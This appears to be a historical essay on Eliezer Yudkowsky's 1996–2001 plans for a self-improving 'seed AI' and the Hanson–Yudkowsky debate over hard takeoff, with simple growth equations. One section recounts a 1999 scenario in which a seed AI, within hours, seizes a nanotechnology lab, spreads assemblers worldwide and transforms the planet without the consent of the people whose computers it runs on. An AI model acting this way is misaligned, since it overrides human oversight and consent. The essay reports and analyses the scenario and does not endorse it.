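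The many AIs of Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast had given way to one AI that a project would build on purpose. He had not ruled out other routes, and wrote in the same message that uploads or people with enhanced brains would also speed up progress. He also had not decided that one mind would hold all the power afterwards. In *Singularity Analysis* he still imagined more than one superintelligence. Some might leave our universe, while others might keep copies of people's old personalities running. In 1996 he had not argued for a future of shared power, but his forecast was compatible with one, and so was the 1998 design, as long as the first AI didn't prevent it.

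### One AI on everybody's computers, 1999

In 1999 Yudkowsky tried to work out how anyone could get from existing software to a seed AI. He later quoted a private note from before dawn on 28 April, in which he thought he might be able to map "the full Path to the Singularity". He had started with the finished seed AI and worked backwards. In his notes he found what looked like a direct route to it from a programming language he was designing, through a compiler that improves itself. (A compiler is the program that translates what programmers write into instructions a computer can run.)

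When O'Regan asked in June whether he had started building the AI, Yudkowsky replied that he had to make sure there was an internet capable of running it and a community capable of coding it. He wanted a huge amount of hardware connected through the internet and a computer community with the will to do the work. Volunteers would write the software as open source, meaning that anyone could read the code and submit improvements. He was therefore working on the new language and on persuading the computer industry to write "scalable software", which becomes better, and not just faster, on a more powerful computer. He counted Eurisko and Deep Blue as examples. The AI would be a single mind, but he expected to spread both its hardware and its development very widely.

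The clearest picture of this stage is *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a timetable posted in October 1999. Yudkowsky called it the course of events he hoped for, so it isn't a forecast. In the timetable, the Singularity Institute, which didn't yet exist, has started a custom called Planetary Computing Day. On the eighth of each month, people around the world donate their computers' spare capacity to a charity.

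In July 2007 the Institute asks for the January 2008 day, and the organisers, who are all Singularitarians, agree as they do every year. The Institute announces that it is testing an AI, in a press release full of jargon that never mentions the Singularity. A hostile group, the Terrahuman Foundation, denounces the test as usual. Journalists have lost interest in the subject, and the newspapers print one or two stories.

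In one scenario, the seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008. At nine in the morning, Eastern time, it gets past whatever had been limiting it and begins to rewrite itself completely, which only people watching a screen at the Institute can see. An hour later it is a Power. It takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement and uses the equipment to make an assembler. By eleven the assembler has quietly copied itself throughout the atmosphere, and there is some "extremely interesting hardware" a few metres below the basement. At two in the afternoon, with "No time to panic," the Singularity takes place across the planet.

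This scenario uses millions of people's computers, but the owners make no decisions and have lent their machines to a charity without knowing what it plans to do with them. The AI needs the machines for only a few hours. By eleven in the morning, the code on the internet has gone back to normal, so even the hardware is no longer distributed. The writings of 1998 had left room for many superintelligences, but here a single new Power acts for the whole planet before anyone can build another. By October 1999, then, Yudkowsky's preferred future no longer included shared power, although he still wanted distributed hardware and development.

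### The Plan to Singularity, January 2000

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a much longer strategy in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, with 2010 as its target date. He said explicitly that he was now describing how to change the future, no longer projecting it. He wrote that Singularitarians would reach their goal once "at least one transhuman" was powerful enough to avert disaster and carry things forward from there.

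The plan for running the AI had changed since the previous October. Yudkowsky wrote in the *Plan* that he had abandoned the idea of running the "Last Program", the final seed AI, across the internet, chiefly because he feared public or government opposition. The Institute would rent a supercomputer instead. Many supercomputers were thousands of ordinary processors wired together, so the hardware was still literally distributed, but the AI would no longer depend on millions of separate owners. He also recommended spreading encryption in case the project needed distributed computing after all.

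The date of this decision is slightly uncertain. The sentence survives in a copy of the *Plan* last modified on 25 April 2001, so he may have added it after New Year's Day 2000. By then, however, he had stopped updating the document and had just put a warning at the top that much of it was obsolete. He therefore probably dropped the internet before the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, and quite possibly before he published the *Plan* at all.

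He still wanted many people to do the work. He argued in the *Plan* that a mind is too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, and that a closed project would use up its money writing and testing a few simple algorithms. Open-source volunteers would therefore develop the central AI architecture, which he called Aicore. He compared it to the shared technical standards behind the World Wide Web, for which other people supply the content. Companies all over the world would likewise write their own modules for Aicore and together form an AI industry.

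The industry's first products would be mundane. Yudkowsky thought investors had lost too much money on AI meant to replace human experts, so he proposed AI that finds bugs and makes software cheaper to write. A company that wanted to analyse its cash flow, for example, would write a module describing how cash flow behaves, and Aicore would supply the general reasoning. Chrystalyn, the first version of Aicore, would lack several abilities that a seed AI needs, such as altering its own design and learning new domains by itself. For most of the *Plan*, there would be many AIs, all well below human level. The single seed AI would come at the end and use techniques the industry had developed for profit.

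He set out fourteen technological steps, from a rough version of his programming language, Flare, to "Transcendence". One of the middle steps was titled "Planetary AI Pool", so the preparations evidently still involved networks of other people's computers. The Institute would begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor.

### A private team, 2000–2001

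Yudkowsky published a new version of his design less than five months later. He announced it on 18 May in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." Only some sections were ready, but he called those self-contained and complete. He still signed the message as a member of the Extropy Institute.

The Singularity Institute was founded that July. Yudkowsky had devoted a chapter of the *Plan* to setting up such an organisation, but the Institute adopted a different strategy. In a warning at the top of the April 2001 copy, he explained that the Institute did not currently plan to use open-source development, and that an AI industry might be unnecessary. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. These stages replaced the *Plan*'s whole technological timeline. He attributed the change largely to a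 better understanding of seed AI, and referred readers to the new design.

Yudkowsky gave up distributed development last, some time between July 2000 and April 2001. This was a larger reversal for him than giving up the internet, because he had argued at length that no closed project could afford to build a mind. In September 1999 he had also criticised AI researchers for confining themselves to systems that a small team could finish in a year. Now he hoped to succeed with a small team himself, though over more than a year. He wrote that the older strategy would be a valid fallback if seed AI proved harder than he expected.

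In June 2001 the Institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length account of what designers would have to do to make such an AI benevolent. In 1998 he had mostly expected a superhuman mind to work out for itself what was worth doing.

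## Who changed their minds and who did not

It is much harder to tell who changed their minds along with Yudkowsky than how his own plans changed. Most extropians may have kept their hopes for uploads and markets, while he gathered new people who had never been attached to those hopes. Or part of the extropian community may have given them up at about the same time as he did, for similar reasons. The surviving documents fit the first account better, but Yudkowsky would have rejected it in 1998, and he had some evidence for his view.

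### The dispute over the "Strong Singularity"

During the September 1998 debate, Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend "explosive growth", meaning sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy. On the 17th Yudkowsky objected to the implication that he was "fighting a lone cause". He wrote that there were many others elsewhere, and named Moravec and Drexler as fellow "Strong Singularitarians". He said he couldn't think of any major technologist in the field who had heard of the Strong Singularity and preferred the soft version. He hypothesized that a mind of perhaps five times human intelligence would very quickly acquire nanotechnology and go on to billions of times human intelligence.

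Hanson replied the next day that he had not meant to imply that. But he asked whether it was clear that these people meant the same thing by the phrase, and why, if so many of them agreed, he could find no coherent analysis in favour of explosive growth in any editorially reviewed publication.

Moravec and Drexler had sent nothing to the forum, so they weren't there to answer. Yudkowsky himself soon gave some reason to think that they meant different things. That same day he posted a parody of the King James Bible, which survives in the selection of posts by Finney and colleagues. In it each man sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession. Drexler, the nanotechnologist, proclaims complete control over the structure of matter, while Yudkowsky, a "cognitive engineer", proclaims that intelligence is the source of all power. The parody is a joke, but it gives Drexler a different Singularity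 from Yudkowsky's a day after Yudkowsky had claimed him as an ally. In a more serious message Yudkowsky wrote that he relied on Drexler for the claim that very fast computers were possible, and that he would reassure Drexler if he worried about how to program them. That sounds as if he didn't know what Drexler thought about AI. Moravec had allowed robots half a century to learn as mammals do, which is hardly a forecast of a hard takeoff, though it leaves open how fast progress would be once machines reached human level.

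Hanson then asked whether any reader other than Yudkowsky found Yudkowsky's first post a persuasive technical analysis. Peter McCluskey, one of the forum's commentators, quoted the question on 21 September but did not say yes. He suspected that Yudkowsky had misunderstood what Hanson was asking for. He also doubted that more than half a dozen people met Yudkowsky's criteria, and thought it quite possible that none of them knew of any informed disagreement with their arguments. If Yudkowsky counted more than a handful, McCluskey thought, he was probably overlooking a fair number who didn't believe in any singularity. This is the closest thing we have to a head-count from the time, but McCluskey seems to have been counting experts who had heard of the idea, so we can't infer from it how many ordinary list members agreed with Yudkowsky.

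More people believed in sudden change than publicly defended the idea. Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff first. John Clark, a list member, argued that AI was one of several paths and that a single path was enough. Hanson complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about speed but wouldn't elaborate on them, and that Drexler had expressed similar opinions in private but had never, as far as Hanson knew, defended them in public. Yudkowsky was unusual partly because he was willing to argue the case at length to an economist who kept asking for definitions.

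Even so, the Strong Singularity was a claim about speed, and a person could hold it without favoring seed AI. Yudkowsky listed eight assumptions behind arguments for a Singularity, and said that an argument usually needed only some of them. Three concern enhancing human brains through surgery or genetics, connecting them to processors, and running them on faster hardware. He expected transhumans "of neurotech or silicate" to trigger the Singularity. Even if Moravec and Drexler had agreed with all of this, it would not show that either of them preferred an AI that rewrites itself.

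### The Singularitarian list and SL4

When a newcomer asked in December 1998 how Extropianism differed from transhumanism, Yudkowsky answered and added that he was "a fanatic Singularitarian". He wanted something smarter, more powerful and more ethical than himself to exist, and he didn't care how, or what happened to the human race afterwards. If somebody handed him a genie in a bottle, wishing for a Singularity would satisfy him as much as building one. He set himself apart from the extropians by how much he wanted a Singularity, and claimed no particular loyalty to AI.

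Other people had already started specialised lists. In September 1998 Mitchell Porter, another of the forum's commentators, set one up to discuss the nature of superintelligence and how to achieve it. Den Otter (1998), in *Singularity mailing list*, recommended a second, called transtopia, for practical ways to prepare for the Singularity and survive it. Den Otter wanted people to watch nanotechnology, AI, implants and human-machine interfaces, and to get rich enough to set up a research facility. So others besides Yudkowsky wanted to stop talking and act, and the people who wanted this did not all settle on a single technology.

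On 5 April 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, invited applications to join his own list, which was to launch on 11 April. Members would pool their time, brains, influence and money to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible through "various 'ultratechnologies'". He reported complaints that the Extropians list had too little discussion of what to do now, that nobody on it had the resources to do anything, and that it had too many bad posts. He hoped to attract internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers, and expected to relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who was interested, because the movement had plenty of brains and not much money.

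Yudkowsky approved each member himself. In *Singularitarians policy* (Yudkowsky, 1999), posted four days later, he welcomed people who never planned to post, provided they were trying to bring about the Singularity. He would turn away the merely curious, because their presence would make others less willing to share proprietary ideas. The charter ruled out discussion of whether a given future is desirable in principle, along with most ethics and philosophy. Members could reply to an article and its author could answer, but anyone who wanted to continue had to write an article of their own or go back to the Extropians list.

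These rules make the list poor evidence that people changed their minds. A sceptic could not join to hear the case and be persuaded, and members who disagreed about fundamentals had to argue elsewhere. Its members had already made up their minds, though not necessarily in favour of AI. Yudkowsky's examples of suitable posts included posts from someone starting an open-source design program for nanotechnology and someone looking for a brain scan.

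*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) keeps the same breadth. Yudkowsky noted that someone else's earlier definition of "Singularitarian" required only advocating the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity, and he added the requirement to act. A Singularitarian could expect a fairly weak Singularity, in which rapid economic growth ends poverty and hunger, and could work on brain surgery or neural interfaces instead of AI. Yudkowsky strongly favoured AI but didn't make it a condition. He also admitted that for many members, activism might so far consist of waiting for something to do.

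Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* describes a narrower group. It defines the technological Singularity as the result of a feedback loop that an AI creates, and treats biology as a longer alternative path. Worley hoped that some reader would "go on to help code the Seed AI". The FAQ is undated, but it discusses Friendly AI, so Worley probably wrote it in 2000 or later. If so, the Singularitarians moved from "various ultratechnologies" to AI in roughly two years, as Yudkowsky's own plans were narrowing. This is the best sign that more than one person was involved in the turn, though Worley doesn't mention ever having preferred another route.

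Meanwhile Yudkowsky had started another list, SL4, which was running by March 2000. The name is short for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale he used for how startling a future technology is to people new to it. A member's later memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes SL4 as a split from the Extropians list, with artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability) as the big topic. The member had drifted onto the Extropians list in the late 1990s, probably from the technology news site Slashdot, and thinks nanobots or cryonics had something to do with it. He may well have changed his mind about which technology mattered most, but he was a newcomer and didn't claim to have given up a theory of markets or uploads.

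The split was friendly. The Extropy Institute lent its server for the SL4 list's first live chat, which Yudkowsky (2002) announced in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*. He called SL4 a "topic focus" rather than a "free speech" list, and people could evidently belong to both kinds of list.

Nobody seems to have published membership or posting figures for either list. Yudkowsky's announcement and Worley's FAQ give no membership figures, and Worley claimed some well-known supporters but declined to name them. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reports about 256,000 messages in the earlier and later Extropians archives together. That gives an idea of the parent list's size, but it counts messages rather than people and includes years after 2001, so it can't show what proportion of people left.

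### Hanson, More and Sullivan

The best-known sceptics of 1998 had heard the case for a self-improving AI from the person who made it, and had answered it. Hanson doubted that intelligence would improve itself quickly enough to cause explosive growth. In 2000 he was still quoting Moravec on competition. More, whose objection had prompted Yudkowsky to write his design, thought that superintelligence would most likely come from integrating people and machines more closely. The version of the extropian principles he issued that year still favoured decentralised power. More was on good terms with people who disagreed with him, so the loan of a chat server in 2002 does not show that he had changed his mind.

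Sullivan kept his view based on firms and markets. On 18 September he told Finney and colleagues that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and probably couldn't build current ones without their predecessors. He expected this loop to continue, with computers doing more of the evaluation and people supplying ideas, but didn't see why it should become explosive rather than exponential. His posts from one month are too little evidence to call him a lifelong opponent, and they don't show what he thought in 2001.

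Finney is harder to classify. In September 1998 he was still pointing out that the Singularity in *Marooned in Realtime* owed little to advanced AI. But in the same debate he defended the idea that machines with enough computing power might multiply humanity's ability to solve problems. He took the possibility of very rapid progress seriously without joining a campaign for it, and many readers were probably like him.

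### Burkhead and "the seed is within us"

Lyle Burkhead had moved in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky. He had read on Yudkowsky's website that the ultimate object was to produce something transhuman through runaway positive feedback, and he responded on the Extropians list on 4 April 1999 in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Burkhead 1999). He generally agreed, but thought the feedback need not be runaway, since it would go at its own pace. He also thought in terms of IA instead of AI, writing that "The seed is within us." He was arranging his surroundings to encourage positive feedback in his own mind and body, which he expected to lead to clear thought and perfect health. He needed no laboratory, and was growing uncomfortable with words like "transhuman".

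Reading Yudkowsky's website gave him "an eerie sense of deja vu", as if he were reading his own notebooks from a decade earlier. At that time he had still believed in AI and had planned a corporation called Recursive Systems, a network of schools and businesses that would make money to create the Singularity. He had picked up the word after a seminar at the Esalen Institute in California in 1988. Nothing came of the plan, and he guessed this was mainly because its messianic pretensions made him uncomfortable.

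Burkhead refused to give money to Elisson, Yudkowsky's AI project of the time, because he thought it rested on the fallacy that intelligence must be doubling if transistor counts and clock speeds were. He said that in ten years Yudkowsky might realise that a person together with the software he has written will always understand philosophy better than the software alone. That holds as long as the person has something to add. Yudkowsky was trying to build a mind to which a person would have nothing to add, and Burkhead gave no reason why such a mind couldn't exist.

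The charter of the Singularitarian list, published the same day, excluded "personal improvement techniques". A follower of Burkhead's version of IA would therefore have had little to discuss there, even though Burkhead and Yudkowsky both hoped for a mind that improves itself.

### How many people turned

There are few dated changes of mind. Yudkowsky went from many AIs in 1996 to a planned seed AI in 1998. Burkhead gave up on AI some time in the decade before 1999. Vinge became more impressed by finely distributed systems between 1993 and 1998. Worley and the SL4 memoirist took up AI, but neither says he held a different theory first. Yudkowsky, who was seventeen when he began, is the only clear case of someone who moved from many minds to one.

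But Worley also names Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose company was building a system called Webmind, so at least one other person associated with the group had his own AI project. Some members may also have described changing their minds in posts that outsiders never saw, because Yudkowsky's list treated posts as semi-confidential unless the sender marked them public.

In September 2000 someone on the Extropians list jokingly suggested renaming believers in the Singularity "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky told him to wash out his mouth with soap, and denied having authority over any other Singularitarian. He had written in the *Principles* that if all but one Singularitarian died in a trucking accident, the survivor would carry on. I think he was sincere, but he had also written the charter, the *Principles* and the plan, and he decided who could join the list. He called the *Plan to Singularity*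 the first attempt at a complete path and claimed it had "no competition". A newcomer who wanted to work towards the Singularity in 2000 would have found his documents first and might never have considered a rival strategy.

It therefore seems more accurate to say that one writer changed course and recruited a group than that a community turned. An explanation has to fit his change of mind and the recruits' choice, and also the refusal of people who knew his arguments well. Each of the explanations usually offered can be put to four tests:

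1. Did the reason come before the change? Yudkowsky had a single AI in mind by September 1998 and a single Power acting for the planet by October 1999. An argument that he first made in 2001 can't have caused either. Dates on documents need care here, because the *Principles* are dated 1 January 2000 but survive in a copy revised in April 2001, and the remarks on Friendly AI may be later additions.

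2. Does it favour one AI, or only AI in general? Chislenko and Moravec pictured a great many intelligent machines, and Vinge could rank a hard takeoff first without inferring that one machine must be behind it.

3. Does it account for those who heard it and did not turn? Hanson, More and Sullivan were intelligent, well informed and comfortable with strange ideas. If an argument was strong enough to move Yudkowsky, there should be some belief, aim or circumstance that made it weaker for them.

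4. Did the people concerned give it as their reason? Yudkowsky's stated reason in 1998, that he thought he could do it himself, is of a different kind from a forecast about computers. His own account may be incomplete, since people don't always know why they changed their minds, but an explanation that he never mentioned needs better evidence than one he gave at the time. For most of the people who joined him, there is no such testimony at all.

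## The hard-takeoff argument

Yudkowsky made two cases for a hard takeoff. In 1996 he argued that computers would take over the research that makes computers faster. By 1998 he was arguing that an AI would redesign itself. Hanson answered both by asking much the same question, whether further improvement gets harder as a mind gets smarter.

### Recursive Moore's Law

Moore's Law is the rule of thumb that computers become about twice as powerful every eighteen months to two years. In November 1996 Hanson wrote to the list that nobody knew how the difficulty of improving a mind grows as the mind improves, and that it might grow so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied on the 16th that it made no difference how the task scaled. In a four-line argument, he claimed that computing power doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers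 experience them. He concluded that once computers are doing the research, computing power goes to infinity in four years, which he believed mathematicians called a "singularity".

Suppose the first machine researchers think at human speed and take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one year by the calendar. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

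2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each term is half the one before, so the total never passes four years, however many doublings the researchers make. With a doubling time of eighteen months, the sum is three years, the figure Yudkowsky used twelve days later in his letter about nanotechnology. In this argument the researchers think faster but never become cleverer, and Yudkowsky thought the added speed was enough.

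Hanson replied the next day that computing power isn't smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the claim about subjective years. Another reader thought bloated software was using up the gains. This reader's home computer from two generations earlier had started in about a second, ready for programming, while the current one first had to load a series of tools.

Hanson's point about subjective years is the more damaging, because researchers who think a thousand times faster still have to wait for a factory to make the chip. In September 1998 he added that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast hardware improved. He also doubted that twice as many people in computer research would halve hardware's doubling time. By then Yudkowsky no longer relied on the argument. The day before, he had called the argument from Moore's Law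 "specious" unless the person making it was a researcher who could describe exactly how to reach the next level of performance.

### Redesign instead of speed

His case in 1998 depended on four claims, which he made in various places without setting them out as a list:

- An AI can read its own program and change its design.
- A better design makes the AI better at designing.
- The improvements do not run out near human level.
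- Each round of improvement takes very little time.

A seed AI can, by definition, read and change its own design, so a critic who accepts that one can be built also accepts that it can modify itself. Max More and Robin Hanson mostly attacked the claim that the improvements won't run out.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky explained the loop in terms of computing power and efficiency, which together determine an AI's intelligence. Computing power is limited in the short term, because even an AI that spreads across the whole internet has only the internet's computing power, and faster chips take months or years to arrive. But efficiency can rise without new chips, because a more intelligent AI is better at improving its own code. A gain in intelligence therefore brings a gain in efficiency, which brings another gain in intelligence.

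How far an AI can improve itself depends on the size of each successive gain. If the first round adds 10 points of intelligence, the next 5, the one after that 2.5, and so on, the AI will never gain more than 20 points in total. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. He thought an AI might sometimes get past it by running ten times more slowly, which would have the effect of ten times the computing power. If each gain is at least as large as the one before, the improvement sustains itself. He called the point where this begins the Transcend Point. After that he expected a Singularity Point, where the AI could also design faster chips or develop nanotechnology, so that its computing power would grow along with its efficiency.

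Bad programming could therefore make the takeoff more abrupt. Yudkowsky thought a crude imitation of a mind might need a hundred times the computing power of the human brain. If it then learned to write code as efficient as the brain's wiring, it could match its old intelligence using only 1% of its hardware and use the rest to become smarter. But human programmers might write code that was more efficient than the brain's wiring. The AI might then reach human level on a tenth of the brain's computing power, with none to spare. It could stay at that level for years, ten at most by his estimate, while the hardware doubled two or three times.

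Eliezer Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might spend a decade at about human level, but he expected a bottleneck followed by "a sharp snap upwards", which would begin below human intelligence and quickly pass it.

### A simple growth model

A small equation makes it easier to see what the two sides disagreed about. Let I stand for the intelligence of whatever is improving itself, and suppose that it grows at the rate

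dI/dt = cIᵏ

The constant c sets the general pace. The exponent k measures how strongly the rate of improvement depends on existing intelligence, after allowing for how much harder further improvements may be to find.

| Value of k | Kind of growth | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (for example ½) | Slower than exponential | Longer than the last (41% longer if k = ½) |
| Exactly 1 | Exponential | Same as the last |
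| Above 1 (for example 2) | Reaches infinity at a finite date | Shorter than the last (half as long if k = 2) |

When k is above 1 and the starting intelligence is I₀, intelligence reaches infinity at time 1/((k − 1)cI₀ᵏ⁻¹). In practice, this means that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the equation stops it, since nothing physical becomes infinite. The 1996 arithmetic is the case k = 2, with the speed of computers in place of intelligence. If the machine researchers benefit from every small speed-up at once, without waiting for a full doubling, their speed reaches infinity in about 2.9 years instead of 4. Sullivan expected the loop in chip design to stay exponential rather than become explosive, which amounts to saying that k is 1.

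Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used similar models for the whole world's knowledge and computers. When people did the research at a steady pace, he got ordinary Moore's Law. When computers did it, at a rate proportional to their speed, he got a singularity. He admitted that it was "surely too optimistic" to assume that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor, because a lot of new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete. He still got a singularity when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when it was proportional to knowledge.

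Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found that any exponent even slightly above 1 still produces a singularity eventually. With c and the starting value both set to 1, an exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1, while an exponent of 1.01 delays it until time 100.

Predicting a hard takeoff, one that takes days or weeks, requires some claim about c as well as the exponent k. If k is exactly 1 and intelligence doubles every two days, it grows a thousandfold in about three weeks, even though the equation has no singularity. If k is 1.01 and c is small, the singularity may be centuries away. Yudkowsky expected a quick cycle because computers work at such different speeds from people. He thought each version of an AI would either reach its full potential within a few hours or bog down in a run that would take centuries, and that it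 would be a strange coincidence if it improved at a pace people found comfortable. That reasoning is reasonable for work the AI can do by thinking, but less so for anything it has to build or test in the world.

Yudkowsky also argued more generally that growth would come in jumps. In *AI big wins*, a message first sent only to Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that any reasonable equation in which a quantity sets its own rate of growth gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". His next example shows that this is wrong. He described ordinary technological progress by the equation t′ = t, where t is the level of technology and t′ its rate of growth. That gives steady exponential growth, which is neither flat nor sharp.

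Yudkowsky then supposed that intelligence rises with technology and sets the rate of exponential growth, and he wrote t′ = eᵗ. Those assumptions actually give t′ = t × t, which grows much more slowly. Both equations go to infinity in a finite time, so the error doesn't ruin his conclusion, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that intelligence keeps pace with technology. He didn't take such equations very seriously, and earlier that month he had offered to bet all his possessions that a real AI would not follow this kind of equation.

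### More's doubt about the step past human level

Yudkowsky considered More's doubt about the step from human-level AI to "drastically superintelligent thinkers" the best objection anyone had raised. This disagreement about speed had already led him to write *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which worked out in detail what one particular machine would be like. He also answered the objection directly on the list, in *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998).

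He strengthened the objection before answering it. He wrote that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might be an accident but might also mean that minds of every kind get stuck at about this level. He thought "the same place as all the other sentients" was not a bad guess for where an AI would stop.

His answer was that human brains don't design themselves. Genes start a process that wires the brain without anything like a human mind's understanding of what it is doing. A brilliant person can't use that brilliance to wire a better brain. If something stopped human intelligence from rising further, the obstacle lies in the wiring process, and we can't infer from it what would stop a mind that could work on its own design.

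He added that an AI with every human ability would already be well past human level, because it would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. It might learn more from less data, too. In his example, an AI that has heard only a hundred words but has worked out the idea of a letter could be ahead of six billion people who know a trillion words between them.

This is a good reply to the suggestion that human level is a natural ceiling, but it gives no reason to think there isn't a ceiling a little higher up. Yudkowsky seems to have known this, since his essay alternates between saying that More could be right and that More could be wrong. He only guessed that the AI would not get stuck again after it understood its own architecture.

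### Many small insights

Hanson based his objection on how improvement usually happens, and Yudkowsky quoted and answered his main points on 8 September. Hanson had argued that people's long history of making themselves more capable has lessons for AI. In his account, people try the easy, valuable improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. The whole economy improves together, rather than one creature improving itself. Large, easy improvements are rare, so most growth comes from accumulating small ones. Hanson therefore questioned why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of large, easy improvements when nobody else had.

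Yudkowsky rejected the comparison, writing, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work." He described human history as evolution optimising humanity, whereas a seed AI would optimise itself. He expected the AI to advance by "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain in intelligence either is enough to produce the next one or isn't. He thought AI research had gone the same way, with "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures", and he named five wins, including neural networks and Eurisko.

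Hanson answered that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress in AI, Yudkowsky could write them on one short page, and whoever understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone. But programmers need years of reading and experience, which suggests that the progress came from many small insights. Hanson also pointed out that Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, had drawn the opposite lesson from it. Lenat believed that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now had to collect a very large number of small pieces of knowledge, as he was trying to do with Cyc.

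Yudkowsky then wrote five lines of the page. In the line for Eurisko, he wrote that heuristics that apply to any domain can also apply to heuristics, and so improve themselves. He compared the five lines to general relativity, which he summed up in two sentences although people take years to understand it. An insight can be large and still need a lot of preparation, so Hanson's test favored his own side. Yudkowsky simply wrote that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed all its major goals.

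Peter McCluskey didn't think the three programs on the list deserved serious consideration as big wins. He noted that research on neural networks had begun in the 1940s and that it was still hard to prove they had helped AI at all. If the Singularity came from advances like these, he wrote, the average person would take a century or so to notice.

Neural networks have since done far better than McCluskey expected, and they underlie today's leading AI models. But that progress took decades and many improvements by many people, so they are a poor example of a sudden win. A smaller recent case supports Hanson's view more clearly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 separate improvements made training 33 times faster, as The Decoder reported in 2026. That is an average of about 4% each. Contributors also said they had spent most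 of their time on ideas that didn't work.

John Clark saw that none of this disproved a hard takeoff. He wrote that even if AI needs a billion small insights, the rate of finding them might rise astronomically. Hanson replied that he would first need to hear why it should. This was fair, but he had also changed his argument. His evidence about small insights counts against one brilliant idea changing everything, but not against a machine that can find small improvements very quickly.

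### Does the list of ideas run out?

Hanson and Yudkowsky continued arguing into late September, after the organised debate had ended, and by then they were much closer to their real disagreement. Hanson restated Yudkowsky's argument in terms of three quantities: computing power, optimisation (roughly what Yudkowsky had called efficiency) and intelligence. The AI could work on any of them, and its success would depend on how much of all three it already had. In the same message, Hanson complained that he had expected an argument for why a breakthrough was plausible, but had found it listed only as a logical possibility. Yudkowsky accepted the restatement almost entirely, and answered the complaint with his claim that such curves are either flat or sharp.

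On 25 September Hanson described an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself. Each idea either fails or makes the AI 10% better. As the AI improves, it can test and carry out each idea faster. But it will sensibly have started with the easiest and most promising ideas, so it has to test more and more of them to find one that works. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than its problems, which in the growth model means asking why k should be above 1.

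Yudkowsky was delighted ("Now _that's_ the kind of argument I wanted to hear!"). He agreed that an AI at a fixed level of intelligence would start well and then slow down, but he thought the outcome depended on whether it reached the next level before it ran out of ideas. He compared the process to climbing a ladder on which each rung makes the climber's arms longer. A climber who can reach the next rung will probably reach the top, but one who can't reach it after four attempts almost certainly won't on the sixteenth, and will hang there until a human comes to help.

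He used the same picture to explain why human progress is much steadier. A society has many mediocre researchers, some good ones and an occasional genius, so it neither races ahead nor gets stuck permanently. An AI would be "a single person" with one level of intelligence. He asked Hanson to imagine that all the world's physicists had exactly the same ability. None would discover Newton's theory of gravity until they were all Newtons, and then they would all remain Newtons until they became Einsteins.

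Hanson said that the programmers who design the AI also try their best ideas first. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the levels an AI pushes itself through, not its programmers' attempts. Each time an AI becomes more intelligent, he argued, it can list new ideas that it couldn't have had before. Hanson accepted that, but said that many familiar kinds of growth, such as that of science, firms and cities, also produce new ideas along the way and had rarely been faster than exponential. He wrote that there was always a "potential" for faster growth, but he wanted an argument that an AI would be different.

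Science has given people better ideas and instruments but has hardly changed the brains that use them, so Yudkowsky was right that we can't infer directly from history what happens when the brain improves too. This weakens Hanson's historical evidence, but Yudkowsky had no evidence to replace it. He had no measurement of how quickly an AI's ideas improve compared with how quickly its problems get harder, and no program from which he could have taken one.

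Yudkowsky had earlier argued that people could only debate usefully by discussing a specific AI. Otherwise, he thought, they were left with "battling analogies" that nobody could resolve. This put his opponents in an awkward position, since the only specific AI available to discuss was his. Hanson, who had read the whole design, found the analysis opaque and its assumptions unusual. Readers who merely found the design interesting had much less reason to expect a hard takeoff than those who thought it would work.

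### Growth rates and total computing power

Hanson accepted that enormous change was possible. In the abstract of his June 1998 paper *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he distinguished the familiar slow mode of economic growth, in which people's impatience limits investment, from a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. He thought historical trends might bring the fast mode in about a century and a half, and asked whether some technology could bring it sooner.

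Hanson disagreed with Vinge about timing. He wrote on 7 September that most thoughtful people would accept almost any change over a billion years, and that Vinge was squeezing it into a few years. He took Vinge to be saying that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do. He objected that progress had become much faster over the last hundred thousand years, although human brains still ran at the same speed. He added that computers had become vastly faster during the last century without much change in the rate of progress.

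Finney replied the same day that faster computers might still be one of the many things that affect progress. They could run simulations too large and detailed for any human mind, he wrote, though these might not help much until they passed some threshold. Perhaps there had been too little computing power so far to matter. He suggested adding up all the thinking done by human brains and all the computing done by machines. If trends continued, machines would make up most of the total within a few decades. If people could also give them problem-solving methods as good as human ones, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by factors of thousands, millions and eventually billions.

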